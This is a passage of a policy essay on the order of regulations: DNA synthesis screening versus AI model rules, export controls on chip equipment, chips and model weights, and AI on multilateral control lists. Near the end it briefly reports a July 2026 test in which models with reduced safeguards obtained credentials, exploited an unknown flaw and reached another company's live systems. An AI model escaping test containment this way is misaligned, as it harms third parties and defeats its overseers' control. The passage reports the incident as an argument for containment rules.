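Screening only helps if people running a dangerous project have to buy DNA from a supplier that screens. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that several scientists pointed out gaps in the November policy in comments to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that someone could split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that the policy applies only in the United States, and that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. The policy also leaves out the benchtop machines that laboratories already own. Manufacturers are encouraged to buy these back but don't have to.

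A statute could fix some of this. The Senate bill would create a system for spotting split orders across suppliers without exposing customers' data. It would also apply to foreign companies that sell to Americans. That would be hard to enforce because American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. No screening law would stop somebody from growing a pathogen taken from a sick animal or stolen from a laboratory.

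Partial coverage is a bigger weakness than it sounds. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% screen and the 90% applies to them. A criminal who picks a supplier at random then has a 72% chance of being caught by screening (0.8 × 0.9), but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid it entirely by ordering from them.

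For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want "strategic ambiguity", meaning that outsiders cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. That is hard to reconcile with AB 1864, which requires compliant suppliers to post a public statement. Honest customers need to know whom they may buy from, but people looking for a lax supplier can use the same information. The only real way to resolve this conflict is a rule that covers every supplier.

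These gaps are the main argument for regulating models first. A model that refuses to help someone grow a virus is an obstacle whether the virus came from a DNA company, an old benchtop machine or a dead bird. Routes that avoid synthetic DNA may also require more laboratory skill, so a model's help could matter more for them. Restrictions on a commercial model can take effect within hours, as one did for Anthropic's customers in June, while the new screening policy will not fully apply until October 2027.

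### How much AI helps a novice

The urgency of regulating models depends on how much their coaching helps an attacker. Early studies found little benefit. In an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people, access to GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone on questions about creating biological threats. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model.

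Because written plans are a poor guide to laboratory work, a later trial tested people in a laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 participants to attempt tasks with or without mid-2025 AI models. The tasks imitated parts of a method for producing viruses. Chan and colleagues reported that novices with AI were not significantly better at completing the tasks, though they made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing the work and struggle to write down.

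Transcripts from the trial point to another cause, the models' often incorrect advice, according to an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio that Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises. This is less reassuring than if novices had failed only for lack of hands-on skill, because newer models make fewer mistakes. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, so a repeat with current ones might not find the same. One later analysis argues that people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier. It shows that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA, though even that route begins with an order to a DNA company.

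AI helps much more with work done on a computer. In a 2026 study covering eight sets of biosecurity tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks specialised questions about laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering in their own fields scored 22.1%. Carrying out a whole experiment requires much more than answering such questions.

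Other groups may also be more worrying than novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology could gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Organised groups can pool their skills. An insider at a laboratory may already have the materials and permission to use them, so screening would do little to stop that person.

The evidence favours screening DNA orders before regulating AI models, but not the kind of screening in California's law. AI helps people most with digital tasks, such as redesigning a sequence to get past screening. It may therefore make sequence matching less effective before it can make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill, so a screening rule needs frequent updates to keep working. The Senate bill would require a review at least every two years and the federal policy at least every four, but California's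 law has no schedule for updates.

### Running both at once

Chan and colleagues argue for defence in depth, with safeguards at several points between the first question to a model and the finished organism. Suppose screening misses 28% of dangerous orders, as in the example above, and model safeguards independently stop half of the people who would place them. Then 14% of the orders would get through. In practice the two safeguards would often fail together, because a person who can strip the safeguards from an open model is more likely to be able to disguise a sequence. The true figure would therefore be between 14% and 28%.

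Both rules can be adopted at once without being equally broad. Industry already supports screening by every supplier, and Congress can vote on it without first settling any question about AI. The rule on AI models could be a narrow one for the adaptation buffer, limiting detailed laboratory coaching and the most capable design tools to verified users while the screening rules come into force.

The model rule could also improve screening. In the *Science* study, companies fixed their software because researchers told them about the flaw before publishing it. Requiring developers to let screeners test new design tools before release would make such early warning routine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. The November policy already requires NIST to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences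 and test suppliers, but only "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

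## The order of controls on chipmaking equipment, chips and model weights

The United States has tried controls at three points in the AI supply chain: the machines that make chips, the chips themselves and, briefly, the weights of trained models. Researchers recommended an order for the first two in 2020, more than two years before the main controls began. The chip controls are therefore the closest thing to a test of a sequencing argument, though an imperfect one.

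### From machines to weights

A chip factory needs many kinds of specialised machine. Photolithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, are probably the hardest to copy. Often one company designs a chip and another makes it. For example, Nvidia designs the H200 and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Data centre operators install such chips by the thousand, developers use them to train AI models, and each training run produces a file of weights.

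Of chipmaking equipment, chips and model weights, equipment has the fewest suppliers. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put the American share of the chipmaking equipment market at 47%, the Japanese at 30% and the Dutch at 17%. Only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, made the most advanced lithography machines. It produced a few dozen a year, at $116 million each, and could not keep up with orders. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, found that only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the lithography equipment China needed for leading-edge chips. A step like this, which every project needs and few suppliers can perform, is called a chokepoint.

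Chips, data centres and model weights are harder to guard than chipmaking equipment. A lithography machine is enormous and its maker knows every customer, while a chip fits in hand luggage and may pass through several resellers. A data centre is easy to find, but its customers can be anywhere. Model weights are the hardest to guard because they are a file. Controls on equipment are therefore the least likely to be evaded, but they take the longest to have an effect because factories keep using the machines they already own.

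### The case for equipment first

Flynn argues that the effect of limiting a country's chip purchases depends on whether it can still buy the machines to make chips. If it can, it builds its own factories, a response known as import substitution. Its chipmakers gain customers, income and experience, foreign chipmakers lose the same income, and after some years the chip control no longer restricts the country's supply. If the machines are already unavailable, the country has to keep buying chips from abroad, and a later limit on chips works.

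Flynn's example is TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. American export controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, so the builders used a Chinese design instead. Less than a year and a half later, TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world, and it kept the title for two years. Flynn says the ban gave the Chinese chip industry technical experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned. The factory that made the processors may have used machines imported under an American programme for trusted buyers.

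Very few teams could design and manufacture a new processor from scratch in eighteen months, so work on the Chinese chip was presumably well under way before the ban. The ban may have determined which chip went into the computer without doing much to create the industry.

Flynn accepted narrow limits on chips for particular users and uses. He and Saif Khan later argued that governments should restrict equipment first and, if that succeeded, allow chip shipments to China only for civilian uses, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Limit China's Access to Semiconductor Equipment Through Stricter Export Controls* (2020). In *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), Khan and Flynn predicted that China had almost no prospect of building advanced chip factories, or keeping them running, for many years unless it could buy American, Japanese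 and Dutch machines.

Suppose a country imports 200,000 advanced chips a year and would need four years to replace them with its own, using imported machines. The order of controls then makes a large difference:

- Chips first: the country has a shortage for four years and then supplies itself. An equipment control at that point comes too late to stop the factory from opening.
- Equipment first, chips four years later: the country has bought another 800,000 foreign chips by then, but it cannot replace them as they wear out or fall behind.
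- Both at once: the country gets neither, and the shortage lasts until it can build its own machines or smuggle enough chips.

Controlling equipment first has a drawback that was easy to overlook in 2020. The buyer can use those 800,000 chips to train several generations of models before the chip control begins, and the faster AI improves, the more valuable those four years are to the buyer. An equipment control also warns the buyer that a chip control may follow, so a sensible buyer would stockpile chips. These are good reasons to start both controls on the same date, but not to start the chip control first.

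Flynn's paper is much less helpful on model weights. Flynn opposed controls on general-purpose AI software, mostly meaning free programming libraries, and assumed that each trained system would serve one narrow purpose, which is not true of today's chatbots.

### What governments did

| Date | Chipmaking equipment | Chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | Dutch government blocks ASML's most advanced machine | Limits on Huawei and other named firms | None |
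| October 2022 | American licences from 7 October | American licences from 21 October | None |
| January 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands commit to controls | No change | None |
| October 2023 | Further restrictions | Limits extended to Nvidia's H800 | None |
| January 2025 | No change | Worldwide licensing | First control |
| May 2025 | No change | Worldwide licensing dropped | Dropped |
| January 2026 | No change | H200 sales to China allowed case by case | None enforced |
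| November 2026 | No change | New limits on remote use and on five more countries | Entry deleted |

The American controls began with individual companies. Mariani recounts in *Export Controls Beyond Security* that BIS put Huawei and 68 affiliates on its list of restricted firms in 2019, and a year later extended the restrictions to foreign-made components produced with American technology. Meanwhile, the Dutch government had reversed its decision to let ASML sell its most advanced machine to China, according to Kucer in *AI Export Controls for National Security*. Controls on the most advanced equipment therefore came first.

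The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) went much further and covered equipment and chips in a single rule. The bureau cited China's weapons programmes, military modernisation and surveillance as its reasons. It would refuse most licences by default, but would consider equipment for factories in China case by case if their owners were American or from certain friendly countries. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the equipment controls took effect on 7 October 2022, limits on Americans helping advanced Chinese factories on 12 October, and the chip controls on 21 October, two weeks after the equipment controls.

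Japan and the Netherlands took longer to control equipment. By Flynn's figures, their companies together had 47% of the equipment market, as much as American companies. Mariani dates the two governments' commitments to January 2023, about three months after the American rule, and they still had to put those commitments into national law. For a while, China faced American chip controls but could still buy a lot of non-American equipment, which is roughly the order Flynn had warned against. The gap probably mattered less than one would expect from the market shares, because it was short and ASML had never sold China its best machines.

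The chip control also left Nvidia free to sell China the H800, a chip it had developed for that market to comply with the American limits, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted it in October 2023, according to CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s. A later BIS rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), again tightened the controls on chips and equipment together.

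Controls on model weights came last, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule created the first licence requirement for weights, although the law firm King & Spalding notes that it excluded open-weight models and any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It also put countries into three tiers. By Mariani's count, about 120 countries faced caps on chip imports and 25 faced a full embargo.

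The control on model weights depended on the chip controls, and it is the clearest case of an earlier hardware control making a later AI-specific rule possible. If a company outside the United States trained a covered model on controlled chips, the rule treated the weights as subject to American law. Companies renting out computing power were also supposed to ask whether a customer meant to export a covered model. BIS could write these provisions because it had already listed the chips in 2022.

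BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before exporters had to start complying (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025)). It promised a replacement, which came eighteen months later in the November 2026 rule that limits remote use by Chinese companies. That rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some American-owned buyers. It formally deletes the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States tightened its chip controls and removed its only standing control on weights on the same day, five months after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

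### H200 sales and Beijing's import limits

The United States had already loosened its policy on older chips. On 15 January, a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify that American customers would not face delays and that shipments of a chip to China and Macau would be no more than half of those to American users. An independent laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. By November the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

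Few of the chips arrived, mainly because Beijing limited imports. It first approved several hundred thousand H200s, worth about $10 billion, but made companies use Chinese chips for some training and most inference (Hindustan Times' *China Approves Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chip, Easing Tension With U.S*). In July Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under individual import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

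About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Even if all ten buyers approved by Washington had received 10,000, the total would be a sixth of the stock in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

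Flynn's argument partly explains this. Once a country has started to replace foreign chips, it has an industry to protect, and lifting the foreign control does not restore its dependence on them. This makes chip controls harder to reverse than they look. Still, the controls did not create Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency. In 2020, Khan and Flynn were already describing tens of billions of dollars of Chinese investment in chip factories.

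### Chinese chips, smuggling and the model gap

Chinese chipmakers have gained a lot of domestic market share, and James describes them as having cornered the market by August 2026. Their market position is weak evidence of how many chips they make or how good those chips are, because the US and Chinese governments have both been keeping the main competitor out. In January, Hindustan Times reported that Chinese chips could not yet match the best American ones.

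Smuggling is even harder to measure. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes it as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets, but gives no figure. Trade statistics don't show its scale either. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but others stayed in data centres that rented them to Chinese companies, apparently within the law as BIS then enforced it. Chipmaking equipment also reaches China without licences. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over such exports, the second-largest settlement in BIS history.

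The gap between American and Chinese models is better documented, at least for hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. One test asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

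The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. The gap may also have narrowed in August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

These figures cannot isolate the effect of the order of controls. Washington restricted equipment and chips within a fortnight of each other, so the figures don't show how China would have fared if it had blocked one while the other stayed on sale. During the same years, Beijing was subsidising its chipmakers, algorithms were improving, and smugglers and cloud companies were opening other routes to chips. A model that trails by ten steps on a simulated network might do so because its developer had too few chips or was less interested in hacking.

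The evidence counts against the strongest predictions. Equipment controls that began together with chip controls did not prevent import substitution, since Chinese chips have still taken over much of China's market. Chatham House also cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone that alarmed American officials because Huawei made it despite export controls. But the phone appeared less than a year after the October 2022 rule, too soon to show how Chinese factories would cope once their existing machines wore out.

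### Did the chip controls slow China down?

There is fairly good evidence that the controls made training harder. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that they raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China. Chinese policy is further evidence. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing was letting in some H200s to ease a training bottleneck temporarily, while still aiming for self-sufficiency. A government trying to promote its own chips would be unlikely to allow these imports if those chips were good enough and plentiful.

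Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power but thinks this matters less and less. Developers can get more out of the same hardware through better algorithms and model designs, and DeepSeek released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. Chatham House adds that countries also compete over how quickly people put AI to use, and small models on ordinary chips are often enough for that. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls may even have sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

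DeepSeek is a poor test of the claim that scarcity speeds up progress, because its R1 model ran on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Its success suggests that the 2022 threshold was too loose, but doesn't show what DeepSeek could have done without those chips. Proponents of the claim would also need to explain why American companies, which want to save money on computing too, would not adopt the same methods once DeepSeek published them.

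The two sides are partly talking about different things. Suppose two developers have equally good algorithms, but one has only a tenth of the other's chips. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as MIRI estimates, the smaller developer can match the larger one's present model in ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1 years. At MIRI's faster estimate for catch-up progress, 60-fold a year, matching that model takes less than seven months. By then the larger developer will have used the same improvements to move ahead again.

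Efficiency gains therefore bring any fixed capability within reach sooner, as Chatham House argues, but they do not close the gap at the frontier. Chip controls delay the spread of a dangerous hacking ability by months, or a couple of years at most, but they can help preserve a lead for as long as the difference in hardware lasts. That difference may grow, since Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that the performance of Nvidia's data centre chips has been rising rapidly.

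Keeping the lead also costs exporters money, which was Flynn's other worry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an estimate that export restrictions would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter. It also cites a study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation, so the lost sales may not have reduced research much so far.

### Groundwork for model rules, or a substitute?

Hardware controls can prepare the way for rules on models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking AI chips now, because they would need to know where the chips are under a later agreement on AI. Having the chips in fewer countries would also help, since fewer governments would then have to join. Licences can also include duties about AI. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese buyer of H200s has to screen its remote customers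 and limit their use of the chips for training and running models. A government could use the same licence to require reports of large training runs, without setting up a new agency.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on officials being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, notice when somebody diverts it through a third country, and stop banned users from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities. A licence file is a useful record of what the buyer promised, but it cannot replace an inspection.

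The United States has mostly used hardware controls in place of rules on models. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) presented the AI Diffusion Rule as a new way of regulating AI. But export controls on chips are aimed at foreign buyers, so they place no duty on an American company training a dangerous model at home. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. A chip licence would not have prevented this, but a rule on how developers contain models during tests might have.

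Chip controls can also undermine the later rules they are meant to support. Licence conditions bind only companies that still want the chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says wider export controls might accelerate China's own chip supply. If Chinese developers move to Chinese chips, Nvidia's sales records will no longer show where China's computing power is, and a chip register like the one in MIRI's draft treaty will depend on Beijing to supply the missing records. That cooperation does not look close, since semiconductor controls were not a major topic when Trump and Xi met in May 2026, according to Mariani.

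A government that wants to attach AI rules to hardware should therefore do it early, while buyers still want its chips. Equipment controls lengthen that period. Chatham House favours a layered approach, with limits on training compute, controls on who can use a model and at what scale, and identity checks on cloud customers, so that someone who gets around one restriction still faces the others. The AI Diffusion Rule was an attempt at something similar. Its control on model weights remained in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

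## Adding AI to lists that cover many technologies

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled chips and model weights in one regulation. A government can also put AI on a broader list with lasers, robots and gene technology, so that it doesn't have to choose which to regulate first. Executive Order 14110 did something similar when it covered both AI models and orders for synthetic DNA. Using an existing list also helps because licensing officers already administer it and exporters know the procedure. However, it is difficult to add a new entry soon enough for the control to matter.

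### From proposal to binding entry

The Wassenaar list covers electronics and computing, so it is the natural place to add AI. A member government proposes an entry, and experts from the other members argue over the technical parameters, such as a laser's power in watts. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that subsidiary bodies prepare recommendations for a plenary, which decides by consensus and normally meets once a year, usually in December. If one member opposes a proposal, it has to wait at least another year. If the plenary accepts it, each government still has to write it into national or EU law.

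The EU's September 2025 update shows how long that last step can take, because it included changes that the regimes had agreed during 2024. Wassenaar's plenary met on 4 and 5 December 2024, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The Commission adopted the new EU list 277 days later, on 8 September 2025. The European Parliament then had until 8 November to object, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The list took effect on 15 November, 345 days after the plenary ended.

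Four-fifths of that time passed before the European Commission adopted anything, so abolishing the objection period would save only about two months. Part of the work comes from the list's length, since the Commission replaces the entire list each time and the 2025 version ran to 251 pages. The United States has been only slightly faster, taking ten months to adopt a set of Wassenaar decisions from December 2019 and eight months to adopt another from December 2021.

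Relaxing a control takes just as long. In December 2025 Wassenaar removed underwater vision and lighting systems from its list because they no longer had military significance. They stayed on the EU list for another 351 days.

A delay this long is tolerable for underwater lamps but much more harmful for AI. If a government had proposed an AI entry in January 2025 and every other member had agreed at the first opportunity, the entry would have reached the EU list in November 2026. At the average rate Epoch AI reports, the cost of a given level of AI performance would have fallen roughly 120-fold by then.

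### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

Countries are unlikely at present to agree to add AI to a broad control list at the first opportunity. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States, Ukraine and Russia but not China. At their December 2025 meeting, the members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, among others. The statement mentions no new entry for AI, chips or quantum computers.

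*The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius, 2026) attributes the gap to Russia, which has used the consensus rule to block new controls on emerging technologies since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Commission also wrote, in a memorandum that KPMG (2025) reproduces, that Russia's behaviour had limited the number of changes in 2024. However, SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that the regimes still made incremental updates in 2025 and that nobody made a significant effort to dismantle them. The Wassenaar Arrangement can therefore still maintain old entries, but it is a poor place to start an AI control.

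Governments that wanted the blocked controls adopted them separately. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025) names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and warns that their lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Sweden's list included integrated circuits for AI and took effect on 1 November 2025, two weeks before the EU list covered many of the same items, according to MAQS (2025). EU law partly addresses the differences between national lists. One member state can require a licence for an item because it appears on another's list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

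The Commission then found a way to act for all 27 states. Article 17(1) of the EU's export law lets it amend the list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted, including those accepted within the regimes. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further controls, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Wassenaar itself had adopted none of these controls, and Cyprus isn't a member, so this reading of the law is slightly strained. Ghebregergis and colleagues record the nickname "Wassenaar minus one".

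The resulting "500 series" put advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, quantum computers and peptide synthesisers (machines that build short protein chains) under control on the same day. This is an example of the *together* option. The entries took effect 176 days after the member states' notice, about half as long as the Wassenaar changes took. A second batch, which the member states accepted on 15 April 2026, took 219 days. The United Kingdom adopted similar entries in December 2025, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

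Counting from the commitment understates how long the controls took, however. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Export controls for critical new technologies to be strengthened* (2025) notes that EU states and partners such as the United States and Japan had been pressing for controls of this kind since 2022. The route also leaves room for a veto, because the Commission relied on the agreement of every member state. One reluctant EU government could probably have stopped the package, much as Russia did in Vienna.

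The Latvian ministry announced that the member states had added "artificial intelligence" to the list, but Hogan Lovells' summary of the additions includes chips for advanced computing and no AI models. So Europe added a broader dual-use control and left the AI-specific rule for later.

### The fourteen categories of 2018

The United States tried a package much earlier. In November 2018 the Commerce Department published a notice in the Federal Register asking how it should identify emerging technologies essential to national security. It named 14 representative categories:

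- biotechnology
- AI and machine learning
- positioning, navigation and timing
- microprocessors
- advanced computing
- data analytics
- quantum information and sensing
- logistics
- additive manufacturing, or 3D printing
- robotics
- brain-computer interfaces
- hypersonics
- advanced materials
- advanced surveillance.

The notice imposed no duties and set no parameters. Under AI it gave eleven examples, including neural networks, computer vision, speech processing, faked audio and video, and AI chips. Together these take in most of the field, and a control on "neural networks" in general would have caught the camera software in an ordinary phone. Officials had to find narrower items, and they did so one at a time. The main results were:

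| In force | Item | Nearest 2018 category | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Software for training neural networks to find objects in geospatial imagery | AI | United States alone |
| October 2020 | Machine tools that combine cutting with 3D printing; software for making chip masks; some forensic and monitoring tools | Additive manufacturing, microprocessors, surveillance | Wassenaar |
| October 2021 | Software for machines that assemble and synthesise DNA | Biotechnology | Australia Group |
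| August 2022 | Design software for a new type of transistor; two semiconductor materials | Microprocessors, advanced materials | Wassenaar |
| October 2022 | Advanced chips and supercomputers | Advanced computing, AI | United States alone |
| September 2024 | Quantum computers and related items | Quantum information | Matching national controls with partners |
| January 2025 | Weights of the largest closed AI models | AI | United States alone; never enforced |

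AI software was thus among the first items in the package to be controlled, less than 14 months after the notice. But the control covered only programs that let a user mark objects in satellite or aerial images through a graphical interface, trained a particular kind of neural network on them and then used the network to find more. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada from the day the rule appeared, because BIS used the temporary 0Y521 category, which does not require prior agreement from the multilateral regimes. Controls in that category lapse after a year unless BIS renews them, and BIS renewed this one.

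Under the Export Control Reform Act, American controls of this kind are meant to become multilateral. The State Department has to propose them to the relevant regime, and after three years without agreement the government can decide whether to keep them unilaterally. The Australia Group agreed to control software for DNA machines. The United States did not control general AI models until the AI Diffusion Rule, more than six years after the notice, and it took almost as long to control quantum computers.

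So the 2018 notice served as an agenda, but its items were mostly handled separately. Items advanced when officials could describe them narrowly and other countries agreed, or when the United States was willing to act alone. None of the rules in the table covered logistics or brain-computer interfaces, although BIS asked for comments on the latter in 2021. How much the notice itself contributed is hard to tell, since officials would presumably have restricted advanced chips in 2022 without it.

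### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports: 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 restrictions among the AI technologies.

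The catalogue is separate from China's dual-use list. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that it rests on the Foreign Trade Law and the rules on technology imports and exports, neither of which belongs to the dual-use regime. Its purposes are also broader. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue in recent years as a list of technologies, such as rare-earth processing, in which Chinese dominance gives Beijing leverage. ChinaTalk also divides the new AI entries into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect state security.

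The AI entries use several kinds of threshold:

- **Scale or rank.** A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model trained with at least 10^26 operations, or having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or usage. Core technology includes weights, source code and architecture.
- **Training data.** The draft bans exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restricts those trained on "important data", whatever their size. One exception covers models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if the developer also meets conditions such as preventing the model from reproducing it.
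- **Use.** High-performance AI agents need a licence, but the draft bans their export if they are for highly sensitive settings such as defence or core government systems. It also bans exports of certain tools that write malicious code and restricts some that find software flaws.
- **Hardware knowledge.** Licences would cover some chip design technology and the methods for linking clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors.

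The compute threshold is the same as in the American rule of January 2025, but no Chinese model would reach it yet. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers are short of chips and often use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of a very large model is active for each task. Total size therefore identifies China's leading models better than compute does.

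How the developer supplies a model matters as much as its size. Suppose a Chinese company has a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and a German customer wants to use it. Under the ministry's explanation, the company has four options:

- It lets the customer use the model through a website or a programming interface. This is not a technology export, so it needs no licence.
- It installs the weights on the customer's servers in Germany. This needs a licence.
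- It runs the model on its own servers in Germany. This is an export, but the company may qualify for an automatic licence.
- It publishes the weights for everyone. This too can get an automatic licence, and technology already in the public domain is outside the controls altogether.

The first answer is the opposite of the one Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave in June, when he treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as needing a licence. China's version is much easier to run because the company doesn't have to know who its users are, but it does nothing about criminals who use the website.

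The last two answers are odd as security policy. The weights are what matter for misuse, yet the company would face a full licence review before giving them to one named German firm and could give them to the whole world after a filing. The rules make more sense as protection for intellectual property. ChinaTalk notes that companies publishing their weights usually keep their training data and training code private, and the draft would let Beijing stop those from leaving China.

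The ban on tools for malicious code fits the security argument better, as does one of the biomedical bans, which covers methods for making pathogens more dangerous by genetic modification or by passing them repeatedly through hosts or cultures. But although the announcement covers both AI and biology, the AI and biology entries in Akin's summary do not refer to each other, and none of the AI entries is specifically about models that design proteins or DNA. A small biological model would be covered only if it met the data test or ranked in the top ten for some specialised ability.

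One part of the package already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The duty covers exports that were already under way and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision with such an interim system and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese state-media outlet, says that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without difficulty, then published models and licensed them abroad.

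Comments closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. ChinaTalk observes that companies have a reason to publish large models early, because any model already public when the rule takes effect will be outside it. The promise of automatic licences weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, since companies cannot be sure of the final terms.

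### Which parts of AI suit a shared list

Controlling AI through a list that covers many technologies does have some advantages. Exporters can use definitions they already know, and one licensing office can see a buyer's applications together. An official might not worry about a chip order or a DNA synthesizer alone but would look harder at a customer who wanted both, along with the weights of a biological model. Separate agencies would probably miss that combination unless they shared their files.

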